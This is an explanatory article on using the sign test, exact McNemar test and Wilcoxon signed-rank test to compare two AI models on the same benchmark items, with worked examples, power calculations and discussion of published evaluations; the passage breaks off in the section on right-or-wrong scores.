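# Sign tests and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests for comparing two AI models on the same benchmark questions

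## Comparing two models on the same questions

The sign test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test are statistical tests for paired data, which have two measurements of each subject. In AI evaluation, the subjects are the questions in a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The two measurements are two models' scores on each question. One model almost always scores higher overall, and the tests help a researcher judge whether its lead is bigger than chance would easily produce. When every answer is either right or wrong, the sign test is the same as the exact McNemar test, and AI papers mostly use the McNemar name.

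A test is called exact if, under certain conditions, it keeps its rate of false alarms at or below a level the researcher picks in advance, on a benchmark of any size and without approximation. This is useful because many benchmarks are small and their scores rarely follow a bell curve.

### Ten items

Suppose models A and B answer the same ten items, where an item is one question or task, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

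| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| D = A − B | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

The last row holds the paired difference D, which is A's score minus B's score on the same item. Its average is 0.2, which matches the 20-point gap between the totals. A beats B on three items, B beats A on one, and they tie on the other six, so the gap comes from the four items where their scores differ. Sorting the items by whether each model was right gives a two-by-two table.

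| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 4 | 3 |
| A wrong | 1 | 2 |

A discordant pair is an item that exactly one of the models gets right. There are four here. If b is the number of items that only A gets right, c the number that only B gets right and n the total number of items, then A's accuracy minus B's is (b − c)/n, which here is (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2.

The two accuracies do not determine the counts in the table. Scores of seven and five could come from discordant pairs that split 2 to 0 or 5 to 3. The 5 to 3 split is weaker evidence that A is better. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal research, GLM-5.2 scores 31.2 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 30.8 percent, but they disagree on 104 questions. GLM-5.2 is right on 53 of these and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the other 51.

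McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, that items on which both sides agree carry no information about a difference. This is true of the difference's direction, but its size also depends on the total number of items. A 3 to 1 split is a gap of 20 percentage points on ten items and 0.2 points on a thousand, and the test gives the same result for both, so the accuracy gap should be reported alongside the test result.

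*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a table of realistic size. The study tested 28 model configurations on 1,273 medical examination questions from MedQA. Two of the configurations, JEV and Luna Decisions, are "decision models", which return a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text.

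| | Luna Decisions right | Luna Decisions wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV right | 1,064 | 60 | 1,124 |
| JEV wrong | 70 | 79 | 149 |
| Total | 1,134 | 139 | 1,273 |

Luna Decisions leads by 0.79 percentage points. All the evidence about who is better sits in 130 of the 1,273 questions.

### What pairing buys

Questions differ in difficulty, and two models tend to find the same ones hard. If A and B answered separate sets of questions, one of them might draw the harder set, and that luck would add to the noise in the comparison. On a shared set, much of it cancels. The identity behind this is

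Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the variance measures how much scores spread around their average and the covariance measures how far the two models' scores rise and fall together from item to item.

In the ten-item example, Var(A) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and Var(B) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance is the share of items both models get right minus the product of their accuracies, 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05. The variance of D is therefore 0.21 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.36, a modest reduction from the 0.46 expected with two separate sets of questions. For JEV and Luna Decisions, the same calculation cuts the variance roughly in half, from 0.201 to 0.102, and the standard error of the gap (its typical chance error) falls from about 1.26 points to 0.90.

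*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a widely used guide to benchmark statistics from the AI company Anthropic, calls this a "free" reduction in variance, available whenever two models tend to do well on the same questions. Its worked example understates the reduction. For two models whose scores each have variance 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, the paper reports that the variance of the difference falls from 1/6 to 1/9. The formula gives 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, which is half the original variance.

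*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares paired and unpaired analyses for 40 pairs of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The unpaired analysis needed 1.33 to 5.39 times as many questions as the paired one, with a median of 2.15. This ratio is close to 1/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. Pairing therefore helps most when the models are similar, which is also when people argue about which is better.

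### What a test decides

A test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement of no difference that the data may give grounds to reject. "No difference" can mean more than one thing, so it helps to specify which meaning is being tested. For right-or-wrong scores, the usual null hypothesis is that a discordant pair is as likely to favour A as B. Since the accuracy gap is (b − c)/n, this is equivalent to saying that the two models are equally accurate in the long run. With a graded score, which has more than two possible values (such as a mark out of ten), two models can be equally likely to beat each other on a question and still have different average scores in the long run.

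The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. Under that hypothesis, four discordant pairs behave like four tosses of a fair coin, and 10 of the 16 possible sequences split at least 3 to 1 in either direction. The p-value for the ten-item example is therefore 0.625, so A's 20-point lead does not show that A is better. For the 70 to 60 split between Luna Decisions and JEV, the p-value is about 0.43. People often misread a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

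A researcher sets a significance level, most often 5 percent, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. The false-positive rate, also called the type I error rate, is the probability of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. An exact test guarantees only that this rate is at or below the stated level.

Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a real difference of some given size exists. A test can have a perfect false-positive rate and no power whatever. With four discordant pairs even a clean sweep of 4 to 0 has a p-value of 0.125, so no outcome could lead to rejection at the 5 percent level. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap δ at that level, a benchmark needs roughly

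n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(D) / δ²

items. Miller applies this to a gap of 3 points and arrives at 969 questions, and so recommends at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. That figure inherits the 1/9. With 1/12 the answer is about 727, though the example also assumes smooth scores with no randomness in the answers, and real right-or-wrong data can be noisier. With the variance found for JEV and Luna Decisions, 3 points would take about 890 questions. A true gap of 0.79 points, the size of the lead in that table, would take about 13,000, ten times what MedQA's test set contains.

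Kotawala found that 11 of the 40 leaderboard pairs were compared on too few items for a test to detect a gap of the displayed size 80% of the time. As Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio of actual to required items is only the test statistic in another form, so it adds no evidence about any single pair. It does show how often a benchmark is too small to support its published ranking.

### Chance, and the questions nobody asked

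The source of chance is less obvious in a benchmark than in coin tosses, but part of it may be the models themselves. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are short pieces of text, and usually picks each one at random according to a list of probabilities. The sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings unlikely tokens have a greater chance of being picked. The score may therefore change when the same benchmark is run again. JEV scored 88.30, 87.98 and 88.14 percent in three runs by Freyer and colleagues.

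Luna Decisions, however, scored 89.08 percent all three times and gave the same answers throughout. Judging by those three runs, its score on those 1,273 questions does not vary by chance. If the scores of two such models differ by even one question, the higher-scoring model is better on this set, and no p-value is needed to establish that.

Miller gets round this by supposing that the questions came at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. Item population is the plainer name. On this view the benchmark is a sample, another sample would have given another gap, and the test concerns the gap over the whole population. Kotawala makes the same assumption and is blunt about why: without it, the gap on exactly these items is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. (That is strictly true only for models whose answers do not vary between runs.)

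NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the first is performance on a fixed set of benchmark questions, and the second is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. Most people who quote a benchmark score want generalized accuracy, because they care about how a model will do on their own questions.

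Treating the MedQA questions as a random sample from an imagined larger population is useful, but examiners wrote them for medical candidates, and no one sampled them at random. A significant result extends to other questions only as far as the MedQA questions resemble a random sample of them, and we can't determine that from the scores.

### Why exact tests, and who uses them

Most error bars on benchmark scores rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller recommends this approach. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for benchmarks with thousands of examples but reject it for small, specialised ones, where it usually produces error bars that are far too narrow. For example, if a model answers all ten questions on a benchmark correctly, the standard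 formula gives an error bar of zero width, even though ten questions leave the model's true accuracy uncertain.

A paired comparison can run short of data even on a large benchmark, since only the discordant pairs count and strong models agree on most items. The common version of McNemar's test approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a smooth curve, the chi-square distribution, which is equivalent to using the normal approximation. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 10,042 items in this comparison, Kotawala compared gemma-7B with Llama-3-8B and found a gap of 0.46 points. The chi-square version gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version 0.054. These are practically the same as evidence, but at a 5 percent threshold only the first is significant. The exact version is the one that guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5 percent.

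Researchers use the exact test routinely. Freyer and colleagues ran it on 273 pairs of models and found a significant difference in 243, after tightening the threshold to account for the number of comparisons. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran it on all 45 pairs among ten models that had attempted 600 computer-use tasks, and found a significant difference in 21 pairs after a similar correction. Their highest scorer overall, GPT-6 Astra, was not among the ten because it was allowed more actions. Even with that advantage, its 3.5-point lead over Claude Opus 5 was not significant at the corrected threshold.

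In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) tested a method for passing information from one language model to another without writing text. They chose the exact test over the chi-square version because some of their discordant counts were small. In a second experiment, on 5,899 questions, they also measured F1, a graded score that gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. For those scores they used a Wilcoxon test, which accounts for the size of the differences as well as their direction.

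Some papers still use the approximate version. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* uses the chi-square form with a small-sample correction. The p-values in *Legal Research Bench* match the uncorrected form. For a split of 52 to 39 between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it reports 0.173, while the exact test gives about 0.21.

Choosing the exact version of a test removes approximation error but leaves other sources of error, most of which are present in the medical study. Freyer and colleagues assumed that their items were approximately independent, while noting that two pairs of questions shared a clinical case. The questions are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Each text-generating model gave one answer per question, so its variation between runs is unknown. Eleven of the 13 decision models were added to the study after the first results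 were in. Dependence is clearer in the benchmark by Lai and colleagues, where the 600 tasks come in sets of ten that share an evolving workspace. The coin-toss calculation is exact for fair, independent tosses, but it is unclear whether benchmark answers meet the equivalent conditions.

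## The sign test and the exact McNemar test

Suppose for now that the tosses are fair and independent. To run the sign test, compute the paired difference D for every item and drop the items where it is zero, which are the ties. Call the number of remaining items m. Model A wins on b of them and model B on the other c = m − b. If each model has an even chance of winning each of the m items, b behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin, and its probabilities are

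P(b = k) = C(m, k) / 2^m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of m. This is the binomial distribution with parameters m and 1/2, or Binomial(m, 1/2). A value of b far from m/2 is evidence against even chances.

### Why the ties can go

Dropping ties looks like throwing data away. For right-or-wrong scores, though, a short derivation shows that they have no bearing on whether the chances are even. Let p be the probability that only A gets an item right, and q the probability that only B does. The difference between the models' long-run accuracies is p − q. If the n items are independent draws, the probability of b wins for A, c wins for B and n − m ties is

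n! / (b! c! (n − m)!) × p^b q^c (1 − p − q)^(n − m)

The probability of getting m discordant pairs at all is C(n, m) (p + q)^m (1 − p − q)^(n − m). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of b wins once m is known:

C(m, b) θ^b (1 − θ)^c, where θ = p / (p + q)

The tie rate has cancelled, leaving θ, the long-run share of disagreements that A wins. θ is 1/2 exactly when p = q, which means the models are equally accurate. Setting θ to 1/2 gives Binomial(m, 1/2), the distribution that the exact McNemar test uses.

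The algebra also works for graded scores if p is the probability that A scores higher and q is the probability that B does. But the test then compares only how often each model wins, not by how much. If A wins 15 items by one mark each and B wins five by ten marks each, the sign test favours A, although B's total is 35 marks higher.

The idea behind the sign test dates back to 1710, when John Arbuthnot, a physician, pointed out that male births had outnumbered female births in London in each of the 82 years from 1629. If male and female majorities were equally likely each year, the chance of 82 male majorities in a row would be 1 in 2^82. Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood published the sign test in its modern form, with tables, in 1946. A year later Quinn McNemar, a psychologist at Stanford, published a test for comparing two percentages from the same group of people. McNemar used the chi-square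 approximation, and statisticians later used his name for the binomial version too.

### Fifteen wins against five

Suppose A and B disagree on 20 items and A wins 15 of them. The probability of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 = 0.0207

This is the one-sided p-value for the claim that A is better. The two-sided p-value also counts splits that favour B just as strongly, and since the distribution is symmetric it is twice as large, 0.041. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gives the general formula:

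p = min{1, 2 × P(Binomial(b + c, 1/2) ≤ min(b, c))}

The cap at 1 matters only when the split is even, because doubling then counts the middle outcome twice. The whole calculation takes one line of code. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with a version of Llama at reducing words to their dictionary forms, uses SciPy's `binomtest(b, b+c, 0.5)`.

A one-sided test is appropriate when the researcher chose its direction before seeing the scores, for example to test whether compressing a model reduced its accuracy. Choosing the direction afterwards to favour the higher-scoring model is equivalent to running a two-sided test at twice the stated level, so a test at the 5 percent level can have a false-positive rate as high as 10 percent.

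Several other versions of the test start from the same two counts.

| Version | Calculation for 15 against 5 | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 × 0.0207 | 0.041 |
| Chi-square | (15 − 5)² / 20 = 5 | 0.025 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | (10 − 1)² / 20 = 4.05 | 0.044 |
| Mid-p | 0.041 − P(b = 15) = 0.041 − 0.015 | 0.027 |

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* uses the continuity correction, which subtracts one from the difference between the counts so that the smooth chi-square curve follows the binomial steps more closely. The corrected test gives almost the same p-value as the exact test. All four versions reject here at the 5 percent threshold. If A had one fewer win, making the counts 14 against 5, the exact p-value would be 0.064, while the uncorrected chi-square test would give 0.039 and mid-p would give 0.041.

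### Why the exact test is conservative

With 20 discordant pairs, the p-value can take only 11 different values. It is 0.115 for a split of 14 to 6 and 0.041 for 15 to 5, so a test at the 5 percent level rejects a true null hypothesis only 4.1 percent of the time. With 19 pairs, the test rejects only when the split is at least as uneven as 15 to 4, and the rate falls to 1.9 percent.

| Discordant pairs | Closest split that rejects at the 5 percent level | Actual false-positive rate |
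|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0% |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 8 to 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.1% |
| 19 | 15 to 4 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 4.1% |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 3.5% |

A test that rejects less than 5 percent of the time when the models do not differ has less power than one that uses the full 5 percent, because its stricter cutoff also makes it miss more real differences.

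Adding a random number to the p-value calculation lets the test use the whole 5 percent. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) gives the standard recipe, which adds the probability of a result more extreme than the one observed to u times the probability of a result exactly as extreme, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With 20 discordant pairs, this test always rejects at 15 to 5 and rejects at 14 to 6 about 12 percent of the time, which brings the false-positive rate to exactly 5 percent. But two researchers with the same 14 to 6 split could reach opposite conclusions because they drew different random numbers, which few people would accept in a leaderboard.

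Mid-p replaces the random number with its average, 1/2, so only half the probability of the observed result counts. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) classes it as an average of p-values, which is not always a valid p-value. *Testing with p*-values* (2020) notes that when the null hypothesis is true, mid-p averages exactly 1/2, whereas the ordinary p-value from discrete data averages more. That excess accumulates when someone pools many small tests. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) derives bounds for pooling mid-p-values that control the overall false-positive rate and still gain a lot of power.

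Unlike the exact test, the mid-p test does not guarantee a false-positive rate at or below the nominal level. If one model wins all five of five discordant pairs, mid-p is 0.031 and the test rejects at the 5 percent level, but a result this lopsided, in either direction, happens 6.25 percent of the time by chance. With 16 discordant pairs, a 12 to 4 split has a mid-p just under 0.05, but a split at least that lopsided has a 7.7 percent probability. Because mid-p is never less than half the exact p-value, the false-positive rate at the 5 percent level cannot exceed 10 percent.

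### Is the guarantee worth the power?

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) advise against using the exact test "in any situation". They calculated the false-positive rates of five tests by adding up the probabilities of all possible tables, so their figures contain no simulation noise. Their 9,595 scenarios cover 10 to 100 pairs, success rates from 0 to 100 percent and five strengths of association between the two measurements.

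The exact unconditional test also guarantees its level. It accounts for every table that n items could produce, rather than treating m as known, and finds the largest false-positive rate over all possible values of the probability that an item is discordant. This takes much more computation.

Kotawala ran a smaller simulation aimed at benchmarks, with 500 items and 1,500 simulated datasets in each of five settings. It also included the paired bootstrap, which redraws the items at random with replacement many times, recomputes the accuracy gap each time, and rejects if the middle 95 percent of the gaps excludes zero. The power runs used an accuracy gap for which the standard formula predicts 80 percent power.

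| Test | Average false-positive rate, 10–100 items (Fagerland and colleagues) | Highest false-positive rate (Fagerland and colleagues) | Median power, 500 items (Kotawala) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 4.30% | 5.37% | 79% |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 1.90% | 3.57% | 76% |
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | 76% |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | 79% |
| Exact unconditional | 3.73% | 4.95% | – |
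| Paired bootstrap | – | – | 79% |

The mid-p test's false positive rate did not exceed 5 percent in any of the 9,595 scenarios. This is compatible with the 7.7 percent above, because Fagerland and colleagues fixed the number of items and let the number of discordant pairs, m, vary. The rate is above 5 percent for some values of m and well below it for others, and in their scenarios the average was always below 5 percent. The chi-square test's rate exceeded 5 percent in 29 percent of scenarios, though never by much. It did so more often with 65 to 100 pairs (52 percent of scenarios) than with 10 to 30 (4 percent), contrary to the usual advice to use the exact test for small samples and chi-square for large ones.

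Because the exact test is cautious, it needs more pairs than the mid-p test to detect the same gap. Fagerland and colleagues found that detecting a true gap of 25 percentage points with 80 percent power took 49 pairs with the exact test and 43 with mid-p, averaged over their settings. They warn that their averages give extra weight to success rates near 0 and 100 percent, where every test rejects less often than it should, so a typical medical study would show false positive rates closer to 5 percent. This is less reassuring for AI benchmarks, where scores near 100 percent are common.

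The differences between the tests shrink at 500 items. In Kotawala's simulation, all five tests had false-positive rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5 percent, and simulation noise alone is about 0.6 points. The exact test's median power was about 3 points lower than the chi-square test's. In their worst settings, the exact test's power missed the 80 percent target by 10 points and the chi-square test's missed it by 5.

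Fagerland and colleagues make a good case for mid-p, but recommending it "in any situation" goes too far. The exact McNemar test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5 percent for every value of m. The good record of mid-p depends on averaging over m in scenarios where every item has the same probability of being discordant, an assumption the exact unconditional test also makes. Benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so their items are unlikely to meet this assumption, which the exact McNemar test doesn't need. Mid-p is a reasonable choice for a researcher who wants a rate close to 5 percent on average, but guaranteeing a rate no higher than 5 percent requires the exact McNemar test and probably somewhat more items. Researchers should choose the test before they see the scores.

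In Kotawala's HellaSwag comparison, gemma-7B won 295 of the 544 disagreements and Llama-3-8B won 249. The p-value is 0.049 by chi-square and mid-p and 0.054 by the exact test, and the bootstrap interval for the gap includes zero. Two methods therefore find a significant difference at the 0.05 level and two do not, even though the p-values differ by only 0.005. If one of Llama's wins had gone to gemma-7B instead, the exact p-value would have been about 0.044. A reader who wants to know which model is better learns more from the size of the gap and from Kotawala's estimate that reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 20,000 questions. On the other six pairs of results within 2 points of each other, none of the four methods found a significant difference.

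### How many disagreements a verdict needs

The smallest possible p-value from m discordant pairs occurs when they all favor the same model. In a two-sided test it is 2/2^m, which is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level therefore cannot give a significant result with fewer than six discordant pairs, whatever the models' scores. A one-sided test requires at least five, since 1/2^5 is 0.031. Stricter thresholds require more. For example, if a researcher compares every pair among ten models and divides the 5 percent among the 45 comparisons, the threshold is about 0.0011 and the two-sided minimum is 11.

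Six is also the smallest lead that can be significant, because for every item B wins, A has to win more than one extra. The smallest significant gap in accuracy on a benchmark of n items is therefore 6/n. Bowyer and colleagues list several small benchmarks used for advanced models, including the AIME mathematics competition with 15 problems and MLE-bench with 75 machine-learning competitions. Their example of a tool-use test has 20 questions.

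| Number of items | Smallest gap that can be significant |
|---|---|
| 15 | 40 points |
| 20 | 30 points |
| 75 | 8 points |
| 500 | 1.2 points |

These are best cases, in which the weaker model never gets an item right that the stronger model gets wrong. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a new method corrects eight of the baseline's errors on 20 problems and introduces one new error. This 8-to-1 split has a p-value of 0.039. If one of the eight corrections fails, so that both methods get that problem wrong, the split is 7 to 1 and the p-value rises to 0.070, although the new method still leads by 30 percentage points.

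Something similar happens when strong models answer almost every question correctly. A discordant pair requires one model to make an error, so the test cannot show a significant difference between two models that make fewer than six errors between them. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 percent on the security benchmark ExploitBench. A rival with five failures on ExploitBench would not differ significantly from a model with none. On a 50-item benchmark, those results would be scores of 90 and 100 percent. Running the same items more times can reduce the noise in the models' answers, but a claim about a wider population of questions needs more questions, or harder ones.

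A large benchmark can have the same problem if the models are closely related. Kotawala compared two Calme variants on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and found that they disagreed on just 52. The split was 32 to 20, which gives an exact p-value of 0.126 even before allowing for the tendency of questions in the same subject to favour the same model.

Medium-sized benchmarks are often too small as well, though less obviously so. *PriorProof* (2026) introduces a measure of how novel the technique in a formal mathematical proof is, and compares it with language models on 76 distinct items. The best language-model setup was right on 15 items that the new measure got wrong, and wrong on eight that the measure got right. Its lead was 9 percentage points, with an exact p-value of 0.210. With 23 disagreements, the split would have had to be at least 17 to 6 for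 the p-value to fall below 0.05. The data are compatible with no difference and also with quite a large one, so the result does not show that the two approaches are equally good.

### Error bars and Bayesian intervals

Many evaluation reports show error bars instead of a test. Bowyer and colleagues measured how well the usual error bars work by simulating benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. For a single model, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100 percent, and for each one they generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong answers at each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then measured each kind of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation had a coverage of 92.5 percent, and coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks.

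To simulate two models answering the same questions, they drew each model's true accuracy independently and drew a correlation between the models' results, with positive values more likely. On small benchmarks, the normal-approximation interval again contained the true accuracy gap less often than it should have, as did the intervals from every other non-Bayesian method they tried. For example, suppose model A beats model B on three of ten questions and ties on the other seven. The standard paired formula gives a 95 percent interval for the gap from about 0.001 to 0.6, which just excludes zero, even though the exact p-value is 0.25.

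Their Bayesian alternative starts from a prior distribution (how plausible each possible value is before seeing the data) and updates it with the data. The program draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, weights each by how probable it makes the observed table, including the ties, and resamples them according to these weights. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the resulting gaps between the two accuracies. The share of resampled combinations in which A's accuracy is higher estimates the probability that A is better.

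This is a useful method, but the simulations don't show that it beats an exact test at controlling false positives, for a few reasons.

- Bowyer and colleagues did not include the exact McNemar test, or any other exact paired test, in the comparison.
- In the main experiment, the simulated models came from the same prior that the Bayesian analysis assumed, which favours that analysis. The authors did rerun it with other priors, and their intervals still approached the right coverage at least as quickly as the normal approximation.
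- Two accuracies drawn at random from 0 to 100 percent differ by 33 points on average. False positives concern models with no difference at all, and when the authors set the two accuracies equal, the Bayesian and normal-approximation intervals had very similar coverage. The Bayesian advantage appeared when the accuracies were further apart.

So their evidence is strongest on estimating the size of a gap. The exact test is weaker at this, though it can also give an interval. For 15 wins out of 20, the values of θ that the exact test does not reject run from 0.51 to 0.91. On a 100-item benchmark, if we treat the 20 disagreements as fixed, this corresponds to a lead of between 0.4 and 16.5 points, compared with the observed lead of 10. The Bayesian interval also allows for uncertainty about how often the models disagree, so it is the better guide to the size of the gap.

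Whichever method a researcher uses, it should work on the paired differences. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compares ways of getting language models to turn written instructions into workflows, scored on 635 rules. Each separate pass rate had an uncertainty of plus or minus 15 to 25 points, so most of the comparisons looked inconclusive. Yet for one model, the exact paired test gave a p-value below 0.001 for a 24-point improvement. This contrast is partly misleading, because the wide intervals account for rules that belong to the same scenario, while the exact test treats all the rules as independent.

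Suppose a Bayesian analysis uses only the discordant pairs and starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The probability that B is the better model then equals the one-sided mid-p-value for every possible split of wins and losses. After 15 wins and five losses for A, for example, both are 0.0133. An analyst who declares a winner whenever the probability that the other model is better is 2.5 percent or less is therefore running the two-sided mid-p test at the 5 percent level. With 16 discordant pairs, this test wrongly declares a winner between equal models 7.7 percent of the time.

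## The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

In the sign test, a win by half a mark counts as much as a win by seven marks. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which Frank Wilcoxon published in 1945, gives bigger wins more weight. It is useful for graded scores, such as rubric marks or the average of several attempts. On right-or-wrong scores, every win is the same size, so the weighting makes no difference.

### Eight rubric scores

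Suppose graders give two models' answers to each of eight questions a mark out of ten. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between the two marks on each question and ranks these differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = A − B | +3 | +1 | −2 | +5 | +4 | +7 | −0.5 | +6 |
| Rank of the size | 4 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

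The ranks of A's wins sum to W⁺ = 4 + 2 + 6 + 5 + 8 + 7 = 32, and the ranks of B's wins sum to W⁻ = 3 + 1 = 4. The two sums always total n(n + 1)/2, which is 36 here, so either can serve as the test statistic.

The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so that a gap of five marks is as likely to favour B as A. If the items are also independent, the differences have sign symmetry, meaning that every pattern of plus and minus signs is equally likely given their sizes. Eight items have 2⁸ = 256 patterns. In seven of them the ranks of B's wins add up to 4 or less: B wins nothing, only the item ranked 1, 2, 3 or 4, or only the pair ranked 1 and 2 or 1 and 3. Doubling 7/256 gives a two-sided p-value of 14/256 = 0.055. The sign test uses only the count of six wins against two and gives 0.29.

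Listing every pattern soon becomes impossible, since 50 items have about 10¹⁵ of them. A recursion does the counting instead. Let c_n(w) be the number of sign patterns on n items in which the ranks of B's wins add up to w. If A wins the item with rank n, the other n − 1 items must supply all of w. If B wins it, they must supply w − n. So

c_n(w) = c_{n−1}(w) + c_{n−1}(w − n)

starting from c_0(0) = 1, with every other c_0(w) equal to zero.

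| Items | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 to 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last row adds up to the seven patterns found above. For 50 items the recursion takes fewer than 64,000 additions.

With many items, a normal curve approximates the distribution well. Under the null hypothesis, the item with rank i adds i to W⁺ with probability 1/2, so it contributes i/2 to the mean and i²/4 to the variance. Adding these over all the ranks gives

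mean = n(n + 1)/4, variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24

For eight items, the mean is 18 and the variance is 51. The observed sum of 4 is 1.9604 standard deviations below the mean, which gives a p-value of 0.04995. The result is therefore just significant at the 5 percent level under the approximation, but not under the exact calculation.

### What the ranks add, and what they assume

The signed-rank test also uses how B's wins rank in size among all the differences. With six wins for A and two for B, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.29 whatever the sizes of the differences. The signed-rank test gives 0.039 if B's wins are the two smallest differences and 0.74 if they are the two largest. In the example, they are the smallest and the third smallest. If B had won item 3 by 0.8 marks instead of 2, B's wins would have been the two smallest differences, and the result would have been significant.

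The signed-rank test can also give weaker evidence of a difference than the sign test. The documentation for SciPy's *wilcoxon*, the Python function for the signed-rank test, reproduces data that Wilcoxon used in 1945, the height differences within 15 pairs of corn plants, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in 13 pairs, and the sign test gives p = 0.007. The signed-rank test gives p = 0.041 because the differences in the other two pairs were large, with ranks 10 and 14 out of 15.

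Using ranks also puts the possible p-values closer together, so the exact test's false-positive rate can get closer to 5 percent. With eight nonzero differences of distinct sizes, the rate is 3.9 percent for the signed-rank test and 0.8 percent for the sign test. With ten, the rates are 4.9 and 2.1 percent. The signed-rank test still needs at least six nonzero differences to reach significance at the 5 percent level, because both tests give the same p-value when every nonzero difference favors the same model.

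*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing machine-learning classifiers, explains that bigger differences count for more in the signed-rank test, but only through their rank by size. If a typing error turned the +7 into +70, the signed-rank p-value would stay at 0.055, but the p-value from a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error, would rise from 0.035 to 0.24.

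For the same reason, the rank sums can favour the model with the lower average score. If A wins 15 items by one mark each and B wins five by ten marks each, W⁺ is 120 and W⁻ is 90, which slightly favours A (p = 0.55) even though B has the higher total.

Using the ranks requires two assumptions that the sign test does not. First, the sizes of the differences must be comparable across questions, so that a three-mark gap on one question is bigger than a two-mark gap on another. This is doubtful if the questions have different rubrics. Second, the differences must be symmetric around zero when the null hypothesis is true. If they are asymmetric, the test can reject far too often even when the average difference is zero.

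Researchers easily miss the symmetry condition. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that 18 describe nonparametric methods, which include this test, as making no assumptions. Papers also state the null hypothesis differently. *Time for a change* states it as a median difference of zero, with symmetry as a separate assumption. *FairLENS* (2024), a study of speech recognition in law enforcement, makes symmetry about zero the null hypothesis itself. If the null hypothesis is symmetry about zero, rejecting it may mean only that the differences are asymmetric.

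### Right-or-wrong scores

When every score is 0 or 1, every nonzero difference has size 1. The usual rule for equal sizes is to give each the average of the ranks they share, so with m discordant pairs each gets rank (m + 1)/2. If A wins b of them, then

W⁺ = b(m + 1)/2

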